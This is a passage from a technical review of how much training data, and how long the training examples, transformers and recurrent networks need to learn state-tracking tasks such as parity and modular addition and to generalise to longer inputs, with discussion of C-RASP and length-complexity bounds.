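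At larger moduli the addition table is harder to learn, so sharing it between lengths should save more examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report κ at modulus 100, but their other results allow an estimate. With chain-of-thought supervision, the transformer needed between 1,600 and 2,500 examples at each of the four single lengths tested. If the other lengths are similar, 29 separate networks would need about 50,000 examples, compared with 19,100 for one network trained on all 29 lengths. κ would then be between 2 and 3, so the low sharing factors at modulus 5 do not hold for every task.

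Aligned supervision poses a different problem because the model outputs a state at every position and cannot see later inputs. A string of 20 numbers therefore also trains it on every shorter length. Mixing lengths adds nothing new to learn, but it makes late positions rarer. Position 20 occurs in every string in the fixed setting, but in only one of every 19 strings in the mixed setting.

If that were the whole explanation, the transformer would need at most about 19 times as many examples. For parity at lengths up to 30, where the limit is 29 times, the number rose about tenfold, from 1,200 to 11,700. But at modulus 5 and lengths up to 20, the number rose more than 200-fold, from 9,200 to 2 million. The step limit may account for some of the excess, since each training step also contains fewer late positions.

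### Learning long strings from short ones

The short-to-long setting shows more directly whether a network applies what it has learned from short strings to longer ones. The training set includes strings of length 10 only after it includes all the shorter ones, but the results imply that the test still included the longest strings.

For parity, about 816 of the 1,020 strings of 2 to 9 bits were available for training, and the rest were held out for testing. The transformer needed 824 examples with chain-of-thought supervision, 856 with aligned supervision and 913 with outcome supervision. In all three formats, it could not handle strings of length 10 until it had trained on some of them, even after training on nearly every available shorter string.

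The LSTM with aligned supervision learned parity up to length 30 from eight training examples, none longer than three bits. It needed 235 examples, none longer than four numbers, to do the same for addition modulo 5.

The dense state-space model came even closer to a pure iterative solution. With aligned supervision and lengths up to 10, its needs nearly match the number of possible pairs of numbers:

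| Modulus | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 25 | 100 | 225 | 400 | 2,500 | 5,625 | 10,000 |
| Examples needed | 26 | 101 | 225 | 397 | 2,500 | 5,600 | 10,000 |

Training sets of this size consist almost entirely of two-number strings. The model learned to add ten numbers from examples of adding two numbers, because adding more numbers only repeats the same update.

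The LSTM was less reliable with many states. At modulus 50, it needed 156,200 short-to-long examples for lengths up to 10 and failed at lengths up to 20. Small errors in its hidden state may build up over repeated updates, and they matter more when the network must distinguish 50 states.

### Sharing and length generalisation

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested networks on strings twice as long as the longest in training. Networks with a high sharing factor stayed accurate, while those with a factor of about 1 or less failed.

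A network that learns one update and repeats it would produce both results. Training strings of every length help it learn the update, which still works on longer strings. A network with a separate solution for each length needs examples of every length, which gives a κ near 1, and it has no solution for lengths missing from its training data.

The correlation may be weaker on tasks with many states. A transformer could share one addition table across lengths but still have to learn separately how far to look back for each length. It would then have a κ above 1 and still fail on new lengths.

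Recurrence does not guarantee a general solution either. With outcome supervision at modulus 5, the dense state-space model learned the task at a fixed length of 10 but did no better than guessing at length 20. When trained on mixed lengths up to 10, it was perfectly accurate at length 20.

With a fixed length, the hidden state only has to be correct at one step. Suppose a network for parity flips its state at every 0 instead of every 1. In a string of even length, the number of zeros is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd, so the network always gives the right answer. In a string of odd length, it is always wrong unless it also swaps its two outputs. A network with swapped outputs is therefore right on every string of length 5 and wrong on every string of length 10.

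The results for parity fit this pattern. The dense state-space model failed at length 10 after training on length 5, but after training on length 10, 20 or 30, all of which are even, it was perfect at twice that length. Nobody examined its hidden states to check the explanation. Training on mixed lengths rules out such a solution, because the same outputs must be correct at both odd and even lengths.

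### When some of the states are missing

Liu and colleagues tested levels of supervision between outcome and aligned supervision by revealing each state with some probability during training. They used strings of 100 symbols and averaged the results over 25 runs.

On permutations of five objects, the transformers became much less accurate as states were revealed less often, while the LSTM kept perfect accuracy at every probability tested. On parity, the transformers handled missing states too, so their weakness depends on the task.

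This experiment did not measure N*, because Liu and colleagues generated new strings throughout training. The networks had plenty of examples but fewer correct states to learn from. An LSTM applies the same update at every position, so it can use a revealed state at any position to improve that update. A transformer that combines inputs in several layers has to learn several operations from the same information.

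Incomplete information about each state did much less harm. In another test, Liu and colleagues told the models only which object was in first place after each reordering, which leaves 24 possible orders for the rest. The best of 25 transformers named that object correctly 99.6% of the time, and LSTMs reached 100%. These strings had only 40 symbols, and a best run is not comparable with an average, so we can't conclude from the two experiments that missing positions are always worse than partial states.

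### Tasks on which recurrent networks need more data

Recurrent networks did badly with chain-of-thought supervision. At modulus 5 and mixed lengths up to 30, the LSTM needed 2.1 million examples in this format, while the transformer needed 1,700. The LSTM needed 47 examples in the aligned format.

The reason is probably memory. With aligned supervision, the LSTM can forget each number once it has added it, so its hidden state only has to distinguish five running totals. With chain-of-thought supervision, it has to read the whole input before it writes the first state, so its hidden state must retain all 30 numbers or equivalent information. There are about 10^21 possible inputs of that length at modulus 5. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the numbers from the input as it writes each state.

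The size of the hidden state had the effect this explanation predicts. For parity at lengths up to 30 with chain-of-thought supervision, an LSTM with 256 hidden values needed 306,400 examples and one with 768 needed 37,100. With aligned supervision, both needed fewer than ten. In the chain-of-thought format, the larger LSTM still did no better than guessing at twice the training length, so its recurrent update did not help it generalise to that length.

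Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, proved that some retrieval tasks do require more data from recurrent networks. In their task, each of N positions holds a value and a list of q pointers to other positions. The correct output at position i is

y_i = g(x_{t_i1}, …, x_{t_iq}),

where t_i1 to t_iq are the pointers, x is the value at each of those positions, and g is a fixed function that the network has to learn.

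With one pointer per position and a g that just copies the value, the task is easy to follow:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Pointer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct output | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also studied a simpler version in which all positions have the same pointers and therefore the same output. The table shows how the number of training examples depends on the input length N, where d is the number of entries in each value.

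| Network | Same pointers everywhere | Different pointers |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with q attention heads | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of N | at least N^c, for some constant c above 0 |
| Feedforward network | at least about Nd | at least about Nd |

In the transformer, each attention head follows one pointer by matching it against the position codes. The same matching rule works at every position, and the scores only have to grow with log N to keep attention on the right one. This is why N has so little effect on how much data the transformer needs.

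A recurrent network can solve the simpler version by keeping only the few values that the pointers select. When the pointers differ, any value might be needed at any position, so the hidden state has to hold information about nearly the whole input. This is true even for the networks in the proof, which read the input in both directions.

The proof then relates a recurrent network's memory to the amount of data it needs. To solve the general task, the network needs weights whose overall size grows roughly with √N, unless its hidden state is enormously wide. Much smaller weights are enough to memorise a small training set. If training finds the smallest weights that fit the examples, the network will memorise the training set until the number of examples reaches some power of N.

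Feedforward networks have a different difficulty because they use separate input weights for every position. In a simple case with one shared pointer, the error after n examples is at least 1 − n/(Nd), where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, the error is still at least 0.5 after 5,000 examples.

These results depend on conditions that favour the transformer. The proof gives the transformer position and pointer codes that already match, whereas a real model would have to learn matching codes in earlier layers. The proof also assumes that training finds the best weights within a given size limit. The bound for recurrent networks applies to training that is biased towards the smallest possible weights, and c could be small.

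Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also ran an experiment without that idealised training, and the results agreed with the theory. They trained transformers, recurrent networks and feedforward networks on the one-pointer task with a standard optimiser, averaging the results over five runs. When the pointers differed across positions, the recurrent and feedforward networks both needed many more examples as the input got longer. When all positions shared one pointer, the number of examples the recurrent network needed was much closer to the transformer's.

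## Which shallow solutions extend to longer inputs

In the pointer task, attention finds the right item with the same matching rule however long the input is. Majority, the task of deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, also has a shallow solution that uses the same rule at every length. Attention with equal weights gives the share of ones, and the MLP only has to check whether that share exceeds 1/2. Parity can start from the same average, but its MLP then needs a separate correct value for every possible count of ones. The majority and parity solutions both need only one layer, so low depth can't explain why parity networks fail to generalise to longer strings.

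A shallow solution extends to longer inputs if one fixed set of operations gives correct answers at every length and training produces those operations rather than others that also fit the short examples.

### From a conjecture to C-RASP

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that transformer layers can perform, and their version, RASP-L, restricts how programs may use positions.

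Their experiments supported the conjecture. But Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that nobody had proved it, and that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to show that a task has no RASP-L program.

Huang and colleagues used a more precise language, C-RASP (counting RASP). A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines, each of which produces a result at every position. A line can check which symbol is at the position, combine earlier results with "and" or "not", count the positions so far at which an earlier result was true, and add, subtract or compare counts. C-RASP has no instruction for taking a remainder or for picking out the latest of several positions.

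*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a program that checks whether a string of brackets of one kind is balanced and nested at most four deep. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and checks that the difference is between 0 and 4 there and at every earlier position. It accepts the string if this check passes at the last position and the difference there is 0. The table shows the program running on a short string.

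| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 4? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Failures so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept if the string ends here? | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the fifth symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The program counts twice, first brackets and then failures, so its depth is 2. The same program works for strings of any length.

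### The guarantee and its idealised learner

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each context length n, the learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks a transformer whose complexity score is close to the lowest among those that reproduce these outputs exactly. The score includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends only on position. The penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the training length.

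The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. A C-RASP program can be turned into transformers whose complexity score stays below some limit at every length, and only finitely many algorithms stay below that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes its first error at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long. Eventually only correct algorithms remain, although the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be.

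The guarantee covers transformers without positional encodings and those with a learned vector for each position. With these vectors, programs can also use repeating position patterns, such as whether a position is odd or even, and look back a fixed distance.

| Task | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Majority | yes |
| Brackets of one kind | yes |
| Copying a string in which no symbol repeats | yes, with a fixed look-back |
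| Whether the length of a string is even | only with repeating position patterns |
| Parity | no |
| Finding the latest write (flip-flop) | no |
| Copying any string | no |
| Adding two numbers of any length | no |

Copying fails because counts hold too little information. Huang and colleagues proved that if an input is split into two halves of length N, all the information the network needs from the first half to process the second fits into a number of bits proportional to log N. A count up to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, but copying a random string of 1,000 bits takes all 1,000, so a fixed number of counts is not enough once the string is long. If no symbol repeats, the network can instead find its place by searching the input for the symbol it has just written.

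### Where the boundary lies for semiautomata

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, identified which semiautomata C-RASP can handle without positional information and proved that all of them can be built from brackets of limited depth. Counters modulo n, permutations and memory units are outside this class. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem builds every semiautomaton from these parts, so a constant-depth cascade does not indicate that a task's solution will extend to longer inputs. For example, permutations of three objects have such a cascade but no C-RASP program.

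Tasks that look almost the same can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Yang and colleagues, for example, compare strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa with strings made of the blocks ab and aabb. The relevant count in both is the number of a's minus the number of b's.

In the first language, a difference of −1 can mean that the string has just started a bbaa block or that it has reached bba. A program can tell these apart by counting how often the difference has fallen from 0 to −1 and from −1 to −2. The two counts are equal only after bba.

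This doesn't work in the second language. The strings aabba and abaab both have a difference of 1, and each rise and fall of the difference occurs equally often in both. But the next symbol can be a or b after aabba, while it must be b after abaab. The program would need to track which block came last, which is the flip-flop problem again. C-RASP can therefore express the first language but not the second, and the trained transformers' ability to handle longer strings differed sharply between the two.

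### How well C-RASP predicts experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise). Training inputs had up to 50 symbols and test inputs up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer strings on those 13 languages but not on the other four.

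Yang and colleagues extended the test to 125 regular languages. Each language had 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, a fifth of them held out, and tests went up to length 500. They supplied the correct state after every symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a C-RASP program and soon collapsed on the others. They repeated the experiment on 100 of the languages with ten times as many strings and found the same split, so more examples of the same lengths don't seem to help when a task is outside C-RASP.

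These are best-case results. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the model settings that worked best on the longest test strings. They tried up to 1,000 random starting points and kept only runs with perfect in-distribution accuracy. The failures are more convincing because even the best runs failed, but on languages that have a program, a typical run may do worse than the runs reported here.

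In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell found that transformers generalise only on a smaller class of languages, those whose automaton never returns to a state it has left. Yang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in the larger class but not the smaller one. Li and Cotterell also trained their models differently, to classify whole strings as belonging to the language or not.

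### Why training struggles with parity

Transformers can compute parity even though no C-RASP program can. The one-layer construction needs a wider MLP for longer strings, but David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) built a fixed-size transformer that computes parity at every length, though they could not obtain it by training.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its sensitivity on a 100-bit string is always 100. A single flip changes the majority only when ones and zeros are nearly balanced, so its average sensitivity over 100-bit strings is about 8.

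High sensitivity is difficult for transformers because attention averages over the input. Flipping one of n bits typically changes an average by only about 1/n, but for parity this change has to reverse the output. The network must amplify the change, and by more for longer strings, using large weights or layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. If the entries of a vector are almost equal, this rescaling greatly magnifies the small differences between them.

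Hahn and Rofin proved that such solutions are fragile, since even a tiny random change to the weights usually destroys the amplification on long enough inputs. For parity, with answers coded as 1 and −1, the expected squared change in the output of a wide network then approaches at least 1, which is the squared error from always answering 0. A network very close to a perfect parity solution can therefore work on short strings and still fail on long ones.

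In transformers trained on parity at lengths from 4 to 30, the effect of small weight changes on the output grew steadily with length. For majority and for reporting the first bit, this effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

This fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that, with outcome supervision, transformers failed to learn parity up to length 20 even when trained on nearly all possible strings. However, Hahn and Rofin's proof assumes that every position can attend to every other, whereas in state-tracking experiments positions can usually attend only to earlier ones.

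### How much parameter space a solution occupies

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how likely random weights are to produce a given function. Once the input is long enough, almost every choice of weights gives a function with many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Functions with no such strings, like parity, therefore occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

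This is a real bias of transformers, since a function chosen at random has no such strings about 37% of the time. But the result also applies to the task of reporting the first bit, which transformers learn easily at moderate lengths.

| Task | Has a C-RASP program | Average sensitivity at 100 bits | Share of 100-bit strings on which no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | about 8 | 84% |
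| First bit | yes | 1 | 0% |
| Parity | no | 100 | 0% |

Zero volume therefore doesn't reliably predict what a transformer can learn at practical lengths. The proof doesn't establish the length at which failures begin, and for the first-bit task that length may be far greater than that of any test input. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume, but have not proved it.

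Their results also depend on whether layer normalisation includes the small constant usually added in practice to prevent division by zero, which limits the amplification. They proved that, with this constant, a transformer with fixed weights eventually fails on every task whose answer isn't always the same, including majority, if each answer must clear a fixed confidence margin. Huang and colleagues' guarantee avoids this limit because their model sharpens attention as inputs get longer and allows step functions, which can turn a tiny difference into a full change of output.

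Training doesn't pick weights at random, so neither a solution's volume in weight space nor its fragility is enough to determine whether training will find it. Sensitivity also can't explain the flip-flop errors, because the correct answer depends on only one stored bit at a time. C-RASP predicts these errors because no C-RASP program can pick out the latest write.

### When the data favours a positional rule

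Even if a general solution exists and is easy to reach, the training data may allow a simpler one. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice. At the second appearance, the model has to predict the symbol that followed the first.

In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger equals the number between its answer and the second trigger. If this gap is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. The model can then learn either of two rules:

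- An *induction head* looks for the earlier trigger and copies the symbol after it.
- A positional rule copies the symbol halfway along the sequence, here at position 5.

Both rules are always right in training, but the positional rule is a spurious shortcut. If the first gap is 1 and the second is 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3, so the positional rule copies an irrelevant symbol from position 5.

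Kawata and colleagues found that the mix of gaps in the training data decides which rule the model learns. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ, the deciding quantity is

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ).

The numerator is the largest single term and the denominator is the sum over all gaps. The ratio has this form because each gap needs its own positional rule, which only sequences with that gap reinforce, while sequences with any gap reinforce the induction head, so its training signal adds up across gaps. But the model must learn the induction head separately for each trigger symbol, so more triggers weaken the signal for each one. With k possible triggers, the model learns the induction head if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/k, and fails on some unfamiliar sequences if R is above another threshold of the same order.

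The formula gives these values for some simple mixes of gaps:

| Gaps in training | Average gap | R |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 to 10, equally likely | 5.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 to 100, equally likely | 50.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 19, equally likely | 14.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 10, with probability proportional to the gap | 7 | 0.10 |

Using more distinct gaps does not always lower the ratio. Ten gaps between 10 and 19 give a lower ratio than a hundred between 1 and 100, because short gaps produce especially strong positional signals. Longer gaps weaken those signals but lengthen the sequences, so training takes more compute. Kawata and colleagues address this trade-off with context length by deriving the mix of gaps that requires the least compute per example. In the table, favouring the longer gaps between 1 and 10 produces the lowest ratio with an average gap of only 7.

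In Kawata and colleagues' theorem for finite training sets, the number of examples sufficient to guarantee the result also increases with variety, growing at least in proportion to the number of equally likely gaps.

The proof is for a one-layer transformer that receives the previous symbol as part of each input and is trained with one large update to each of two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues saw a similar switch between the two rules in experiments with standard training.

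Varied distances help here because the model can search for the trigger. The chain-of-thought format that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for modular addition has no such marker, because the same number can occur many times in the input. Finding the next number is then like copying a string with repeated symbols, which no C-RASP program can do. This may be why transformers needed so many more training examples when lengths were mixed, even though more varied distances might have been expected to help.

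### Where the theory is silent

C-RASP correctly classes parity, permutations and the flip-flop as tasks on which transformers don't generalise to longer inputs, but it is less useful for judging how long an input a given network can handle. It can't explain why Li and colleagues' scan models stayed accurate on longer inputs than their parity-first models did, because both kinds were solving a task outside C-RASP.

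Transformers can also fail on longer inputs when the task is inside the class. For example, a C-RASP program can handle two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep, by keeping separate counts for each kind at each level. But Liu and colleagues' transformers made errors on longer bracket strings, even with shifted position numbers or no positional encoding. The 40-symbol training strings may have been too short for the guarantee to apply, or the transformers may not have learned the general solution.

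Huang and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover rotary encoding, which most current language models use. Models with rotary encoding could track overwritten variables well beyond the training length, and models with threshold relative attention solved the flip-flop tests, even though both tasks require finding the latest write. Changing how transformers handle position may therefore let them generalise on more tasks, at least over the lengths tested.

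The guarantee also doesn't specify how many examples a network needs, because it assumes an idealised learner that has the correct answer for every input up to the training length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, that also allows for a growing vocabulary, but its guarantee relies on an idealised learner too.

The evidence for pretrained models is mixed. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, Veitsman and colleagues treat C-RASP with positional information as a model of what transformers are likely to generalise on. Their fine-tuned GPT-2 behaved much as C-RASP would predict, both on finding first and last occurrences and on copying. Yang and colleagues chose not to test large language models because these models' results depend heavily on prompt format and training data.

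## The trade-off between longer examples and more examples

Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be or how many a network needs. Both affect whether a network learns to handle longer inputs.

Longer examples and more examples can't always substitute for each other. Suppose the task is to decide whether a bit string contains at least 50 ones. For strings of 40 bits the answer is always no, so a network that always answers no would be right on all of the roughly one trillion possible strings. At 100 bits, just over half of random strings contain at least 50 ones, and more examples help the network find the exact threshold.

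Nogueira and colleagues (2021), cited in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, found something similar with addition. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

### Bounds based on model size

Most theoretical bounds on sample complexity depend on how many different functions a network could compute. The more there are, the more likely a wrong one fits the training examples by chance. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) derived such a bound for transformers whose weights are limited in size. They treated two functions as the same if their outputs on the sample inputs were nearly equal, and calculated a capacity V from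 the number of distinct functions. With n training examples, the gap between training error and error on new examples is at most about √(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

V grows only with log T, where T is the input length. Increasing T from 100 to 1,000,000 symbols triples log T, so about three times as many examples are enough to keep the same gap. V grows this slowly because attention weights add up to 1. If every attention score is slightly off, the output changes in proportion to the largest error, not the sum of all T errors.

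This doesn't mean that parity can be learned from few examples, because the bound assumes that the weights stay within the same limits as T grows, and a network that counts ones needs a larger MLP for longer strings. The bound is better suited to functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, which Edelman and colleagues proved that transformers with small weights can represent.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) allows weights of any size and measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a type of network can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The paper's transformers use hard attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions.

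Both results concern in-distribution accuracy. If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, the bounds limit the error on new strings of up to 40 symbols, but not on strings of 41.

### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define length complexity as the length that training examples must reach to determine the right rule for all lengths. For a set of candidate rules F, it is the smallest n such that any two different rules in F give different answers on at least one string of length n or less.

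If two candidates agree on every string up to the training length, no learner can determine which is correct. If every two candidates disagree on at least one such string, a learner that has all the answers up to that length can try the candidates in order of complexity and keep the first that fits. Chen and colleagues proved that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter inputs.

For automata with at most c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to determine the rule for every length. Parity has two states, so strings of up to two bits should be enough. The empty string, 0 and 1 show that the two states give different answers and what each input does in the starting state. The strings 10 and 11 show what each input does in the other state. Together, these strings cover all four combinations of state and input.

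Parity therefore doesn't need long examples if the only alternatives are other two-state automata. But length complexity depends on the alternatives as well as the task, and a transformer can also represent many rules that match parity up to 40 ones and differ from it beyond that. Only strings with more than 40 ones can rule these out.

Telling similar rules apart can require long examples, even when the rules only involve counting. The rules "more than 1/2 of the bits are ones" and "more than 51/101 of the bits are ones" are both one-layer C-RASP programs. They agree on every string of up to 100 bits and first differ on 101-bit strings with exactly 51 ones. For one-layer programs of this form, with constants no larger than M, Chen and colleagues proved that a training length proportional to M² is enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with H comparisons in the first layer,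 their bound is M raised to a power proportional to H.

### Replacing a long string with a short one

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) obtained bounds for one- and two-layer versions of the idealised transformers in Huang and colleagues' proof. They find a short string that has nearly the same effect on a network as a long one. For example, if the output depends only on the share of ones, ten bits with three ones can replace 10,000 bits with 3,000 ones. If every long string has a short replacement that works for both the learned network and the correct one, then two networks that agree on short strings also agree on long ones.

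A parity network that counts may have no such replacements, because it may treat a count of 60 differently from every count in its training data.

For one-layer transformers of fixed numerical precision, the sufficient training length grows polynomially with the size of the weights, the number of symbols, the period of any repeating position pattern and the distance the network can look back, and it also grows as the permitted error shrinks. The inputs must be long enough for attention to settle on the positions with the highest scores. In the worst case, the length needed for this is exponential in 1/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the highest score and a lower one. For two layers, the bound on the training length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

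Izzo and colleagues tested these predictions on tasks such as averaging every p-th bit. The error levelled off as the test strings got longer. Longer training strings lowered this level, and larger values of p raised it. Two-layer transformers behaved the same way when predicting the next symbol from what had followed earlier occurrences of the latest k symbols.

These results apply to errors across all inputs or to fairly regular data. No bound on average error can hold for every distribution, because some symbols might appear only in strings longer than any in training.

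### Why no algorithm can compute a general bound

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that these bounds cannot be extended to all C-RASP programs, or even to all programs of depth two. For each program size, some training length is enough, but this length grows faster than any computable function.

The proof turns equations into sets of strings. A string can represent 2 × 3 = 6 with two x's, three y's and six z's, plus marked copies y′ and z′ that help with checking:

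x x, then three repetitions of z z y z′ z′ y′.

At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the z′'s by the number of x's. At every y′, it checks that the z's and z′'s are equal in number. Each block of z's must then be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. The program uses a few more counts to check the order of the blocks. Addition is easier to check, and combining these checks gives a program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution to a given polynomial equation.

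Some short equations have enormous solutions. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049, and a string encoding it has more than 3 × 10^18 symbols. The program for this equation rejects every shorter string, so no shorter string can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

No algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution. We would write the equation's program, compute the length for programs of that size, and run the program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would be equivalent to the program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. But no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

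Chen and colleagues had already proved in general that a computable bound on length complexity exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two rules in the class are equivalent. Given such an algorithm, one can compute the bound by going through all pairs of rules up to a given size and searching for the shortest string that separates each pair that differs. They used this connection to show that no computable bound exists for context-free grammars, a standard way of describing nested structures.

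The impossibility result also holds for transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers but compute attention averages precisely enough to count over the whole input. It doesn't contradict the two-layer bounds. Chen and colleagues' class excludes constant offsets, so it can't express even brackets nested to a limited depth. Izzo and colleagues require the network's output to change smoothly with its inputs, which seems to prevent the exact equality tests that the equations need.

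The result describes the worst case among programs of each size, so individual tasks can still be easy. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, for example, transformers trained on fairly short strings generalised to the tested lengths on every regular language with a C-RASP program.

A computable bound does exist if the network also rounds its attention weights. When attention is spread equally over n positions, each weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, so the network can count only up to a fixed limit. For these fixed-precision transformers, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that the necessary length is at most exponential in the size of the network, and that some networks need exponential length. With p bits per number, one layer can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, no string shorter than 65,536 symbols distinguishes this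 rule from always answering no.

| Candidate rules | Sufficient training length | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with up to c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP of a simple form, constants up to M | proportional to M² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP, H comparisons in the first layer | M to a power proportional to H | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer idealised transformers | polynomial in the size of the weights, once attention is sharp | Izzo and colleagues |
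| Two-layer idealised transformers with smooth operations | exponential in the size of the first layer's weights | Izzo and colleagues |
| All C-RASP programs of depth two or more | no computable bound | *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* |
| Fixed-precision transformers of any depth | exponential in the size of the network | *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* |

These results all assume that the learner has every string up to the stated length, so they leave open how many examples it needs.

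### One bound for both quantities

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combine the number of examples and their length in a single bound for fixed-precision transformers. They assume that some transformer, the teacher, computes the task perfectly. The learner then chooses a student, a transformer that reproduces the teacher's outputs on all the training strings.

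They then construct an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the student and the teacher have disagreed yet. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 once it has read ten 1s in a bit string, while the student always outputs 0. The automaton only has to count 1s up to ten. It moves to a new state at each 1, stays where it is at each 0, and enters a permanent "disagreement" state at the tenth 1.

This automaton is loop-free, meaning it can stay in a state but never return to one it has left. Henry and colleagues show that the same is true for any student and teacher of this type. With fixed precision and no positional encoding, such a network can record that something happened earlier in the string, but later symbols can't erase that record. The longest possible chain of moves, C, is 10 in the example. If the student and teacher agree on every string of up to C symbols, the automaton can't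 reach the disagreement state, so they agree on all strings.

A real training set is only a sample, so the next step is to bound the error at the training length. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until it finds a network that fits every training string. A network that is wrong on a share ε of strings fits all N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N. The learner succeeds once networks that fit the examples despite this error are much rarer than correct networks.

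Correct networks are rarer when more weights must have particular values. Multiplying the number of such weights by the logarithm of how many values each weight can take, then adding a small term for the desired confidence, gives a quantity B. With N training examples, the error at the training length is at most B/N with high probability. For a learner that may pick any network that fits the examples, B grows with the square of the student's width. For Guess and Check, B grows with the student's width times the teacher's, because many settings of a wide student's spare weights leave the answer unchanged. If the student is 256 wide and the teacher 16, B is about 16 times smaller for Guess and Check.

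The final step relates the error at the training length to the error on longer strings. If a long string will eventually cause a disagreement, there is some chance that the disagreement has already appeared within the first K symbols, where K is the maximum training length. When all s symbols are equally likely, each new symbol moves the automaton forward with a probability of at least 1/s until the outcome is settled. The chance that K symbols are enough is therefore at least

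a = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C),

the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. The error on strings of any maximum length from K upwards is then at most

ρB / (N · a), with ρ = s/(s − 1).

The factor ρ appears because the training strings are drawn from all strings of length at most K, so some are shorter than K. It is 2 for bit strings and close to 1 for large alphabets.

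Henry and colleagues also proved that this kind of trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. They designed tasks with d hidden yes-or-no answers, where a string reveals an answer only if it completes a chain of C moves. Any learner whose average error on long strings is at most a quarter must still have an average error of at least d/(8Na) on those strings.

### A worked example

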